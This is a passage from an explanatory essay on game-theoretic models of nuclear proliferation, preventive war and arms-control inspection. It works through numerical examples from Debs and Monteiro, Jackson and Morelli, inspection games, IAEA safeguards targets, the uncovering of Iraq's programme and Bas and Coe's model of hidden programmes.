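Suppose export controls raise the cost of a programme from 0.1 to 0.15, with p still at 0.5. The suspect state still builds 71 per cent of the time. But the deterrer can now attack less often and still make building a break-even gamble, so it holds back 83 per cent of the time when it has found nothing. The chance of war falls from 64 to 46 per cent. Export controls may therefore prevent wars even when they don't visibly reduce the number of programmes. If the cost reaches 0.18, the suspect state stops building.

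Halving the cost of war, C, to 0.1 makes the deterrer willing to attack when it is only 28 per cent sure that a programme exists. To keep the deterrer in doubt, the suspect state now has to build less often, 43 per cent of the time. The deterrer still attacks as often as before when it finds nothing, but it finds fewer programmes because fewer exist, so the overall chance of war drops to 57 per cent. The share of wars that are mistaken more than doubles, to 44 per cent, because the suspect state is innocent more often.

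Debs and Monteiro find the same pattern when the game runs indefinitely. Each round repeats the first period until the suspect state has the bomb. In this version, an attack removes the chance to build only for a fixed number of rounds, after which the suspect state can try again. The deterrer can spread the losses from a war over the rounds of safety it provides, so a strike that disarms for longer in effect means smaller losses per round.

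War is possible in more cases when the effects of a strike last longer. If a strike would delay a programme only briefly, the deterrer may prefer to let the suspect state get the bomb, even though it would have fought to remove the danger for good. As the effects last longer, the deterrer becomes willing to fight over smaller gains and on weaker suspicion. Where war is possible, it then happens less often, because the suspect state builds less often, but a larger share of attacks hit a state without a programme.

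In the long game, deterrence also requires better intelligence. The suspect state pays for its programme once but benefits from the bomb in every later round. The more it cares about the future, the less the cost matters, and the detection rate needed to deter it rises towards 100 per cent. Concessions can sometimes persuade it not to build, though Debs and Monteiro show that they can fail even between very patient states.

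### When both sides can arm

Only one player in this game can arm, and the other must rely on intelligence. Similar unpredictability appears in models where both states can arm. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) starts with two states that have no secrets from each other. Both invest in military strength, then bargain, and go to war if the bargaining fails. The paper shows that each state has reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

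Meirowitz and Ramsay show in *Investing in Failure* that, in many standard models of bargaining, war is possible in equilibrium if and only if the states arm unpredictably. In a numerical version of their small example, two states dispute a prize worth 1, and the only settlement on offer is half each. If either refuses, they fight. Each has secretly chosen to be weak, which is free, or strong, which costs 0.27. In a war between unequals, the strong state gets 0.8 and the weak one 0.05. Two strong states get 0.2 each, and two weak ones 0.4 each. Strong states refuse the settlement, hoping to meet a weak opponent, and weak ones accept it.

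If both states were sure to be weak, each would get 0.5. Either could then arm in secret, refuse the settlement and get 0.8, less 0.27 for arming, which leaves 0.53. If both were sure to be strong, each would get 0.2 − 0.27 = −0.07, and either would do better to stay weak and get 0.05. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each arms one time in five. They go to war unless both are weak, so war occurs 36 per cent of the time. Each state gets 0.41 on average, compared with 0.5 if neither armed.

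The example also has an equilibrium in which one state is always strong, the other is always weak and they always fight. They fight only because the example allows no split other than half each. Both would rather accept any split that gave the strong state more than 0.8 but less than 0.95 than fight.

The uncertainty in this example comes from the states' own incentives. A state gains by arming in secret when its rival trusts it to be weak, just as the suspect state gains by building when the deterrer trusts it not to. Meirowitz and Sartori mainly ask whether war can be avoided, and Meirowitz and Ramsay point out that this reveals little about how often it happens. Debs and Monteiro can give exact frequencies because they reduce arming to a single yes-or-no decision by one state.

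Seeing the other side's weapons does not always prevent war. Jackson and Morelli model two countries that choose their arms at the same moment, see what the other has chosen, and then decide whether to fight. If war costs too much ever to be worthwhile, neither arms and there is peace. If war costs very little, they may arm and fight at once to save the expense of staying armed. In between, they arm unpredictably and war breaks out some of the time. In one example, the winner takes half of the loser's future output and both countries value the next period half as much as the current one. They then arm unpredictably when war costs between an eighth and a half of one period's resources.

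No fixed level of arms lasts. If both countries are heavily armed and neither attacks, either could trim its forces slightly, save money and still be too strong to be worth attacking, so both keep trimming. Eventually they are so weak that one of them would gain by arming heavily and attacking. Jackson and Morelli prove that the equilibrium always contains three levels of armament. Doves arm lightly and are sometimes attacked, hawks arm heavily and sometimes attack doves, and countries in between arm just enough to deter the hawks. Without these deterrent forces, being a hawk would be better against any opponent, so there would be no doves left to attack.

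They also find a reversal like the one with detection, in which war becomes rarer when heavy arms become more decisive. Being a hawk becomes more attractive, so for the choices to stay in balance, hawks must meet doves less often, and more countries choose the middle level. Similarly, a greater chance of a binding settlement reduces war but increases the number of hawks, and leaves the two countries no better off overall. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that war is a punishment for entering a dispute, so an institution that makes war less likely may encourage states to arm.

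Jackson and Morelli contrast their result with an earlier model of Powell's, in which countries take turns to arm. Each country knows that its rival will see what it has done and can respond, and the result is lasting peace. So timing matters as much as visibility. The deterrer can respond to a visible programme before the bomb is ready, which is why the threat of an attack is enough when p = 1. After a successful sneak-out, the deterrer can see the bomb, but the bomb is already usable, so the deterrer is no better placed than a country in Jackson and Morelli's model facing a rival army.

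### What the result rests on

At p = 1, the deterrer never has to carry out its threat, but this result assumes that attacks always work. Suppose an attack stops the programme only 65 per cent of the time. The deterrer still attacks when it has proof, because its expected gain of 0.65 × 0.36 = 0.234 exceeds the 0.2 it loses by going to war. But a state that is sure to be found out now builds anyway, because it gives up 0.1 for a 35 per cent chance of gaining 0.36, which is worth 0.126. The two states therefore go to war even though nothing is hidden from either.

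The model also assumes a single deterrer, which bears all the losses from a war and receives all the benefit. Suppose instead that two governments would each lose 0.18 if the suspect state got the bomb, and that whichever of them attacked would lose 0.2. Neither would attack alone, even though the bomb would lose them 0.36 between them, so the suspect state could build in the open unless they agreed to share the losses from an attack.

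The model's most important assumption is that there are no false alarms. Evidence of a programme is always conclusive, so the deterrer will certainly act on it, and the suspect state knows that. Suppose instead that the services detect a real programme with probability 0.9, well above the threshold, but also report one in 5 per cent of the cases where there is none. If the deterrer were sure that the suspect state never builds, it would dismiss every alarm as false, and a state that did build would get away with it. Complete deterrence is therefore impossible, however good the detection, as long as innocent states sometimes set off the alarm.

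Both states again randomise in the new equilibrium. The suspect state builds about 6 per cent of the time, just often enough that an alarm is 56 per cent likely to be real. The deterrer attacks after about 80 per cent of alarms, which leaves a programme with a 28 per cent chance of success, the level at which it breaks even. War breaks out in about 8 per cent of disputes, far less often than at p = 0.5, but 44 per cent of these wars follow false alarms.

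Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, in *Attacking the Unknown Weapons of a Potential Bomb Builder*, study a deterrer with fallible intelligence facing a state that can open its facilities to inspection and that alone knows how much doing so would harm it. They find that less accurate intelligence makes the deterrer more aggressive, while very accurate intelligence restrains it. In equilibrium, the deterrer may attack a state that refuses inspection even when the state has not built a bomb and the deterrer's intelligence correctly indicates this.

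## Designing inspections that deter cheating

Debs and Monteiro's game takes the detection probability as given, but in practice governments can raise it, mainly by sending inspectors to check a state's nuclear material. Inspectors can't check everything all the time, so they have to choose what to check, when and how carefully.

### How much detection is enough

In the simplest inspection game, the suspect state decides once whether to cheat. It gets 0 if it complies, gains d if it cheats unnoticed, and loses b if the inspectors catch it. (In the last section, b stood for a belief.) If the inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)d − pb on average. Complying is at least as good once p reaches d/(d + b). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, that threshold is 25 per cent.

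The 72 per cent threshold in the last section comes from the same formula. In that example, success added 0.36 to the state's payoff and building took away 0.1, so d was 0.26. A state caught building lost only the 0.1. Dividing 0.26 by 0.36 gives 72 per cent. For the threshold to fall to 25 per cent, a state would have to lose 0.78 when caught, almost eight times as much. Light inspections can therefore deter only a state that would lose a lot if caught.

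Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, apply this reasoning to a night watchman. A thief needs 15 minutes to steal a work of art, and a round of the museum takes about as long, so a twelve-hour night has 48 periods in which the theft could happen. If the thief's loss from being caught is three times his gain from the theft, 12 rounds at unpredictable times, an average of one an hour, are enough to deter him. A watchman who would notice a theft only half the time needs 24 rounds. Avenhaus and Krieger admit that museums set the number of rounds by common sense, but the calculation at least shows what assumptions about the thief that choice implies.

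### Why the inspector should announce a plan

Inspections cost money, so the inspector also needs a reason to carry them out. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 1 and always exposes cheating, and exposing it saves the inspector a loss of 20. As in Debs and Monteiro's game, both sides randomise in equilibrium. The inspector visits 25 per cent of the time, and the state cheats 5 per cent of the time, which is just often enough to make a visit worth its cost.

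If the penalty is tripled, so that the state loses 90 if caught, the state still cheats 5 per cent of the time, but the inspector visits less often, 10 per cent of the time. Similarly, in the last section, a more expensive programme made the deterrer more relaxed and left the number of programmes unchanged. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) reports that a paradox of this kind disappears in simulations where limited numbers of citizens and inspectors imitate each other's behaviour. Such simulations may describe fare-dodgers and ticket inspectors well, but they are a poorer description of the few governments that might want a bomb, because those governments have hardly anyone to imitate.

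Another way out for the inspector is to move first. Suppose it announces a 26 per cent chance of a visit, decided by a draw that everyone can check is honest. With a penalty of 30, the state now does best by always complying. With a penalty of 90, an 11 per cent chance is enough, so a heavier penalty now saves the inspector money while the state still complies. But the inspector must keep paying for visits that never find anything.

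Game theorists use the term "inspector leadership" for an inspector announcing a plan and committing to it. The mathematician Michael Maschler applied the idea to inspections in 1966. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) argues that it suits inspections naturally, because an inspector can publish a plan and stick to it, while a state that intends to cheat can hardly do the same.

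### Allowing for false alarms

Measurements of nuclear material always contain some error, so a small shortfall may or may not mean that somebody has taken material. Inspectors who react to small shortfalls will catch more cheats but also accuse more innocent states.

Suppose a false alarm gives an innocent state a payoff of −10, because of the disruption and embarrassment before the inspectors clear it up. Complying is then worth slightly less than 0 on average, so deterring cheating requires a higher detection probability. With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 30, the required probability is (10 + 10α)/40, where α is the false-alarm rate. Suppose also that the shortfall the inspectors are looking for is 1.5 times the standard deviation of their measurement error. Their choice of α then determines how often they catch a cheat.

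| False-alarm rate | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance needed to deter | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 25.3% | cheats |
| 1.6% | 26% | 25.4% | complies |
| 5% | 44% | 26.3% | complies |
| 20% | 74% | 30% | complies |

The inspectors should choose a false-alarm rate of about 1.6 per cent, the lowest rate that deters cheating. A more sensitive test would raise more false alarms about innocent states without improving deterrence. Avenhaus and Krieger choose the false-alarm rate in the same way.

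The chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that the great majority of inspected parties comply. Most alarms will therefore be false, even with a good test. If one state in 100 cheats despite the threat, only about 14 per cent of the alarms raised under the 1.6 per cent rule will be genuine.

In the last section, false alarms made complete deterrence impossible because a deterrer that trusted the state would ignore the alarm. An inspector can remove this obstacle through leadership, which means committing in advance to follow up every alarm, including those it expects to be false. The state complies because it knows the inspector will do so. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that under reasonable assumptions the inspected state then obeys the rules. The commitment is believable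 when following up means another visit and a second measurement. A deterrer's threat to bomb a country after every alarm, despite knowing that most are false, would be much harder to believe.

### Spreading a few visits over time

Most inspectors have a fixed budget. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the American research organisation RAND, studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events. One of its examples is a nuclear test ban under which inspectors could investigate only some of the tremors that might have been explosions.

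The smallest version has two periods and one inspection. The state can cheat at most once, and it knows when the inspector has come. It gets 1 if it cheats and escapes, −1 if it cheats and is caught, and 0 if it complies. Let x be the probability that the inspector comes in the first period.

- If the state cheats at once, it loses 1 with probability x and gains 1 otherwise, which is worth 1 − 2x.
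- If it waits, it learns whether the inspection has gone. With probability x it has, and the state can cheat safely in the second period and gain 1. Otherwise the inspector is sure to come, so the state complies and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth x.

The inspector makes the state's expected payoffs from cheating in the first period and from waiting equal by setting x, the probability of an early visit, to 1/3, which makes the game worth 1/3 to the state. The inspector is more likely to wait, because an early visit leaves the second period unguarded. The state cheats in the first period one time in three. Overall it complies in four cases out of nine, cheats successfully in four and gets caught in one.

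A larger penalty does not solve the problem. If the state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if caught, the inspector comes early only 20 per cent of the time, and the state can still expect to gain 2 on average. Avenhaus and Krieger note that no penalty will deter the state completely, because it can always wait and cheat only if the inspector has come early. If it could not see the inspection and had to fix its plans in advance, like the museum thief, it would face a 50 per cent chance of being caught and would comply, so a single inspection would be enough.

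Inspections can deter cheating with fewer visits on average if the number of visits is not fixed in advance. If the inspector visits in each period with an independent probability just above 25 per cent, the state always risks inspection, whatever happened earlier, so it complies in both periods. This takes about half a visit on average, compared with the one fixed visit that failed to deter the state. However, the inspector must be able to make two visits, which will be necessary about one time in 16. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public device to make the random choices.

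If the number of visits has to be fixed, each extra visit makes cheating much less attractive. Over four periods, with the payoffs of 1 and −1, cheating is worth 0.6 to the state if the inspector has one visit, 0.27 with two and 0.07 with three. Von Stengel also lets the state steal repeatedly, with the largest reward for the theft that completes the material for a bomb. If the penalty for each theft is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many thefts the state intends or has already carried out, which inspectors seldom know.

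Leadership helps here too, but less than in the one-shot game. If the inspector in the two-period example commits to inspecting in the first period with a probability slightly above 1/3, the state does better to wait. It then cheats only if the inspection has been used, about one time in three, and is never caught. So the state complies fully only while inspections remain. Leadership helps most when the inspector also loses by catching a cheat, because the inspections have then failed to deter. If the inspector loses 1 from cheating it misses and 0.5 from cheating it catches, the state cheats in seven cases out of nine without commitment, compared with about one in three with it.

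### The IAEA's targets

The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) lists three inspection objectives for states under a full inspection agreement: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency has quantified the first objective.

The basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Iran's missing 440 kg of uranium, if all of it is enriched to 60 per cent, contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

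The agency also has timeliness goals, which depend on how quickly a state could turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the agency estimates that this would take from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. It aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of plutonium still in used fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

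Game theory can help to meet such goals with few visits. Suppose inspectors take full stock once a year and can add one surprise visit, at the end of the first, second or third quarter. A state that has to plan in advance can begin diverting material at the start of any quarter. The inspectors' best plan is to choose the first quarter with probability 1/3, the second with 1/2 and the third with 1/6. The diversion then goes unnoticed for at most five and a half months on average, compared with up to a year without the surprise visit. If the state can wait until it has seen the surprise visit, the best average the inspectors can guarantee is six months.

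Seals, cameras and unattended instruments save further work by keeping a continuous record between visits. If a container's seal is intact, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. When they lose this record, as they have at Iran's bombed sites, they must measure the material again.

### How many cans to open

Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each declared to contain 1.6 kg of plutonium. To obtain a significant quantity, the state must replace the plutonium in five of them with something else. How many cans should the inspectors open?

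If a store holds 100 cans, five of them false, and inspectors check a share s of the cans at random, each false can escapes with probability 1 − s, and all five escape with a probability of about (1 − s)⁵. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, (1 − s)⁵ must be 0.1, so 1 − s is about 0.63 and the inspectors should check about 37 cans. The exact calculation, which allows for never checking the same can twice, also gives 37. In a store of 1,000 cans with five false ones, they would have to check about 370.

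The agency has typically planned its random checks for a detection probability of 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the material and the kind of check. Each target would deter the states whose threshold, d/(d + b), is below it.

| Chance of finding a false can | Cans to check out of 100 | Deters the state if being caught costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | four times the gain |
| 25% | 6 | three times the gain |
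| 50% | 13 | as much as the gain |
| 90% | 37 | a ninth of the gain |

The state could instead take half the plutonium from each of ten cans. The inspectors would then need to check only 20 cans for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten, but they would have to measure each can accurately enough to notice that half was missing. A cheat who takes less from each of more items forces inspectors to replace quick checks of many items with careful measurements of a few.

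No single target detection probability suits every state, because governments differ in how much they want a bomb and how much they fear exposure. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a dispute within the IAEA over attempts to use one for all states. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". Since the early 2000s the agency has designed a separate approach for each state, using six factors that it calls objective, including the state's nuclear industry and its cooperation with inspectors. None of them measures how badly the government wants a bomb, although in the model that matters as much as anything else. The omission is understandable, because an international agency could hardly rank its members by suspicion and keep their consent to inspections.

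The agency must also divide its effort between states. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* shows that the best division depends on how much a small effort achieves. Suppose that spending the whole budget on one of two states gives a 60 per cent chance of catching it if it cheats, and that a 25 per cent chance is enough to deter either. If half the budget gives only a 20 per cent chance, an even split deters neither state. Picking one state at random and spending the whole budget on it gives each a 30 per cent chance of being caught, which deters both, provided they cannot find out in time which was picked. If half the budget gives a 40 per cent chance, an even split is better.

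### Iraq's undeclared programme

Every calculation so far depends on a list of things to inspect that the state itself has supplied or agreed to. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's conclusion that the items it had safeguarded in India, Israel and Pakistan in 2024 remained in peaceful use. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them. This is consistent with the agency's conclusion because none of the three has joined the NPT, and inspectors see only what their agreements cover.

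Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. About twice a year, inspectors went to Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its research reactors, and the fuel was always there. Routine inspections did not cover other buildings at Tuwaitha, where Iraqi scientists were studying enrichment, or the enrichment plants that Iraq was building elsewhere.

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors powers they don't have in ordinary states. In April 1991, as a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up any material or equipment that could be used for nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors could go to undeclared sites, and governments gave them intelligence about where to look. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. In June the inspectors followed a tip about hidden equipment to a military base near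 Fallujah, where guards kept them out. Some of them saw a convoy leaving by another gate and photographed it while soldiers fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying large components for electromagnetic enrichment, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. In July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium. In September inspectors found documents on weapon design in Baghdad, and Iraqi forces surrounded them in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

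Iraq's declared fuel had not been safe either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq secretly began preparing to extract the fuel's highly enriched uranium. Inspectors found all the fuel in place that November. The bombing that began in January 1991 stopped the work, and Iraq admitted to the plan only in 1995. As in Dresher's game, a state that diverts material just after one inspection has until the next to finish, and in Iraq inspections were about six months apart.

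Inspections may still have influenced Iraq, which spent years and a great deal of money on secret enrichment even though it already had highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. Fear of the inspectors may be part of the reason, though the fuel would also have been enough for only a bomb or so. If so, safeguards worked at Tuwaitha by pushing the programme elsewhere.

### The Additional Protocol

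The agency already had the legal right to look for undeclared material. The basic agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, as the IAEA's glossary explains. But inspectors had concentrated on whether declarations were correct and had few means of finding out whether they were complete. In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2 to change this, and in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. *Inspection games in arms control* lists the perceived failures of the NPT system in Iraq and North Korea among the problems that came to dominate game theorists' research.

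The protocol extends reporting to uranium mines and to material that the agency has exempted from normal accounting. A false declaration becomes riskier because inspectors can compare it with trade records, satellite pictures and reports from other governments. The protocol also extends inspectors' access to places where the state has declared no nuclear material.

Inspectors can take environmental samples on site by wiping equipment or walls with clean cloths. A laboratory then examines particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across for traces of uranium and plutonium. A single particle can reveal that someone has handled a kind of material that the state has not declared. Such a sensitive test can easily cause false alarms, so inspectors work in teams of at least two, use kits packed in a clean room, and can wipe their own hands and clothes beforehand to check that they have not brought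 the particles with them. They may not sample a whole region in search of a hidden plant until the agency's board has approved that technique and the procedures for it.

A state that wants a bomb will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught, so the value of checking one route depends on the risk of detection on the others. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of diversions from declared sites but only 10 per cent of hidden programmes. A state that is deterred only when the chance of being caught is at least 25 per cent will build a hidden plant, and raising the 90 per cent to 99 will not stop it. If the agency shifts some effort from declared sites to finding hidden ones, so that the figures become 60 and 30 per cent, the state will comply. This is the best argument for making fewer routine checks at declared sites in countries where the agency has seen no sign of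 undeclared activity. The agency first reached that conclusion about a whole country in 1999 and began reducing routine checks in such countries in the early 2000s.

The figure of 30 per cent is invented, and nobody can calculate the real one. With 100 cans, inspectors know how many they have opened and how many are left, but they have no list of hidden plants to sample from and don't know how many they have missed. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a technological arms race between hiding nuclear programmes and detecting them, so the probability may also change from year to year.

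The protocol is voluntary, and a state that plans a sneak-out has good reason to reject it. An innocent state with military secrets sometimes does too. Disarmament specialists face a similar problem when they check warheads, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) studies how to confirm that a warhead is real without revealing its design. No comparable method exists for searching a military base.

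## Estimating how far a hidden programme has got

In Debs and Monteiro's game a programme takes one round, so the deterrer only has to judge whether one exists. Real programmes take years and often stall. A deterrer that knows about one may do better to wait, if it can tell how close the programme is to a bomb. Analysts can calculate how long a state needs to build a bomb if it is using known plants, but if the plants are hidden they have to rely on occasional intelligence and the fact that no bomb has appeared yet.

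### Breakout time

Analysts calculate breakout time from how much enriched uranium a state holds, how highly enriched it is, and how much enrichment work the state's centrifuges can do in a month. Suppose that making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes 12 units of work, starting from natural uranium, and that the state's plants do one unit a month. Its breakout time is a year. If it already holds partly enriched uranium that represents nine of the 12 units, its breakout time is three months, and doubling its centrifuges would cut that to six weeks. Because breakout time depends on both the stock and the centrifuges, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited both, aiming to keep breakout time at a year or more.

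The figure covers only making the material, not turning it into a weapon, and it assumes that the state has decided to go ahead. In July 1965 British intelligence judged that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, according to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, a study of Cold War intelligence files. India's test came almost nine years later. Israel justified its June 2025 attack on Iran by citing a near-term nuclear danger, while most intelligence agencies believed that Iran had not started to build a weapon, as The Cipher Brief reported. Both claims can be true of a state that could make the material quickly but has not chosen to.

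Breakout time is a poor guide to a sneak-out, because analysts can only count the plants they know about. If the state in the example also had a hidden plant as large as the declared one, it would need half the time, and nobody outside would see it start.

A 1964 American estimate went wrong in a similar way. Photographs showed that a Chinese test site would be ready within about two months. According to the Jewish Policy Center's *America's Nuclear Nightmares*, the CIA nevertheless did not expect China to have bomb material until mid-1965, because it assumed the material would come from a small plutonium reactor at Baotou. China exploded a bomb made of enriched uranium in October 1964.

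Even the ordinary calculation is largely guesswork for Iran in late 2026, because inspectors cannot verify its highly enriched uranium or the plant at Isfahan.

### A programme that advances by chance

Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* models a deterrer that must judge progress it can't see. A programme starts in an early stage, passes to a late stage and then produces a bomb. Because research involves trial and error, the programme advances in each period only with some probability. The deterrer sometimes receives a reliable report of the current stage, and otherwise hears nothing. Everyone learns immediately when a bomb is finished.

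The suspect state in this model always builds. The programme costs it nothing directly, and without an agreement the deterrer responds only to how far the programme has got, so the state gains nothing by stopping. The deterrer therefore knows that there is a programme, but not how far it has got.

Even a deterrer that knows a programme has reached the late stage may leave it alone. In the running example, a suspect state that expects to have the bomb soon will go without any share of the pie in the meantime rather than fight, so the deterrer can keep the whole pie while it waits. If the programme has a 20 per cent chance of finishing in each round, waiting is worth 0.61 to the deterrer and war is worth 0.60, so it waits. If the chance is 25 per cent, waiting is worth 0.58, so it attacks. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), a dissertation with an earlier version of the model, shows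 that a deterrer willing to tolerate a late-stage programme will also tolerate an early one. The suspect state will then eventually get the bomb. From here on, suppose that the deterrer loses less from war, so that it would attack any programme it knew to be late.

When no report arrives, the deterrer has to estimate the stage. Let u be the chance per period that an early programme moves up, and f the chance per period that a late one finishes. (A programme that moves up can also finish in the same period.) After n silent periods since the programme was last known to be early, the estimated probability that it is late is

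uS / (1 + uS), where S = a + a² + … + aⁿ and a = (1 − f)/(1 − u)

Suppose 1,000 programmes all start in the early stage, with u = 10 per cent and f = 20 per cent. In the first period 100 move to the late stage and 20 of those finish at once, leaving 900 early and 80 late. The deterrer would have seen a finished bomb, so it knows its opponent is not one of the 20. The chance that the programme is late is therefore 80/980, or about 8 per cent.

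| Silent periods | Still early | Late | Finished | Estimated chance that it is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 80 | 20 | 8% |
| 2 | 810 | 136 | 54 | 14% |
| 5 | 590 | 210 | 199 | 26% |
| 10 | 349 | 193 | 458 | 36% |

The estimated chance that a programme is in its late stage never passes 44 per cent, however long the deterrer goes without a report. Suppose that 90 programmes are unfinished, 50 of them early and 40 late. In the next period five early programmes reach the late stage, making 45, and nine of those finish. That leaves 45 early and 36 late, so the late share is still 44 per cent. Late programmes finish at twice the rate at which early ones move up, but programmes arriving from the early stage replace some of them, so both groups shrink by a tenth. A deterrer that would attack only if it thought the late stage more likely than not will therefore never attack without a report.

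The estimated chance that the programme is in its late stage levels off only if finishing is easier than moving up to that stage. If the two chances are swapped, so that programmes move up quickly and then get stuck, the estimate reaches 80 per cent after ten silent periods and keeps climbing towards certainty. A deterrer who judged the programme to be in its late stage would then almost certainly be right, though the bomb might still be many periods away.

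The ceiling also depends on others learning of a finished bomb. A state that wants concessions will usually want them to know, but there are exceptions. On Bas and Coe's reading of the record, American intelligence had concluded by 2001 that North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s, though its first test came in 2006. If finished bombs can stay hidden, the 458 finished programmes in the last row of the table remain possible, and after ten silent periods there is a 46 per cent chance that an attack would come too late.

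In practice, deterrers are often unsure whether a programme exists. Suppose the deterrer initially thinks the chance is 50 per cent, which adds 1,000 innocent states to the 1,000 programmes in the count. The chance that it faces a late-stage programme then peaks at about 13 per cent after eight silent periods and falls afterwards, because more years without a bomb make it more likely that there is no programme. A government that is sure the programme exists will instead take those years as a sign of hidden progress.

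### Surprise bombs, crises and premature wars

Bas and Coe prove that the deterrer's best plan is to attack if a report shows the programme in the late stage, or after a fixed number of periods without a report, which may be infinite. That number falls when war would be less damaging or when the bomb would shift the balance of power more.

Suppose that the deterrer attacks once its estimate passes 30 per cent, which takes seven periods without a report, and that a report arrives in 20 per cent of periods. The first column of figures shows how often each ending occurs in this case. The second shows the results if the deterrer attacks only after a report, and the third shows them if reports arrive twice as often.

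| How it ends | Attacks at 30%, few reports | Attacks only on a report | Attacks at 30%, twice as many reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect state gets the bomb | 36% | 56% | 35% |
| Attack after a report that the programme is late | 29% | 44% | 56% |
| Attack on suspicion, programme late | 11% | 0% | 3% |
| Attack on suspicion, programme still early | 24% | 0% | 6% |

In the first case, the same two governments with the same aims could end up with a bomb, a well-timed attack or a war fought too soon, depending only on luck in the laboratory and in intelligence gathering. Bas and Coe therefore warn against attributing every difference between cases to the costs of war or the balance of power.

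The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years before the date American intelligence had thought most probable. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American wartime bomb project, predicted it would take the Soviets 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

A crisis builds when no reports arrive and the estimate rises towards the level that would trigger an attack. The crisis ends if a report shows that the programme is still at an early stage, because the estimate then drops to zero and starts to rise again. In the first case in the table, each rise has a 58 per cent chance of ending this way. Coe suggests that the confrontations between the United States and Iraq in the 1990s followed this pattern, with Washington preparing for war until inspectors found that Iraq's programmes were still rudimentary.

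If no such report arrives in time, the deterrer attacks on its estimate alone. If the programme turns out to be at an early stage, Bas and Coe call the result a mistaken war. This differs from the mistake in Debs and Monteiro's game, because the suspect state really was building a bomb but was further from success than the deterrer feared. "Premature war" is a better name for it. Starting such a war can be sensible at the time. At an estimate of 31 per cent, the deterrer knows it is probably attacking early, but does so because the risk of attacking too late is worse.

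### Why delaying a programme can help it

Slowing a programme can make it more likely to succeed, because the deterrer may then wait longer before attacking. Suppose that sabotage halves the programme's chance of reaching the late stage each period, from 10 to 5 per cent, and that the deterrer still attacks when it puts the probability of a late-stage programme at 30 per cent. Its estimate now levels off at 21 per cent, below that threshold, so it waits for a report. The programme takes 20 periods on average to reach the late stage instead of 10, but its chance of eventually producing a bomb rises from 36 to 56 per cent. The deterrer still benefits from the delay, and a real government might lower its threshold for attack or use the time to negotiate.

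In Bas and Coe's simulations, a substantial speed-up in a programme usually makes the state less likely to get the bomb, because the deterrer attacks so much sooner. Premature wars also become more common. A small speed-up can improve the state's chances, because it may not be enough to bring the attack forward by a whole period. A state that receives modest foreign help without alarming anyone is more likely to finish.

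More frequent reports nearly always mean fewer premature wars, as the last column of the table shows, but they do little to reduce the chance of a bomb in the cases shown. Reports catch late programmes, but they also reassure the deterrer about early ones, which gives those programmes more time. The second effect can be larger if the deterrer is very impatient. When it attacks after a single silent period, doubling the frequency of reports raises the chance of a bomb from 2.4 to 3.1 per cent.

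### Whether deterrers behave as the model predicts

Bas and Coe tested the model against the history of nuclear programmes. They counted a programme as nearing success if American intelligence's most likely range of dates for the bomb began within four years. They used American estimates even when the deterrer was another country, because they had no estimates from other countries.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes a study of 219 peacetime cases. A preventive attack followed in about 6 per cent of cases where the programme seemed to be nearing success and in 1.9 per cent of the rest. Deterrers were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. The percentages imply at most 13 attacks, and perhaps only a handful, so the finding about serious consideration is stronger evidence.

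There have been so few attacks that the choice of which to count matters a lot. Bas and Coe left out the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which they judged to be punishment, and included the American invasion of 2003 and Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007. They report that their more tentative additions, on Libya and Iran after 2000, do not change the overall result.

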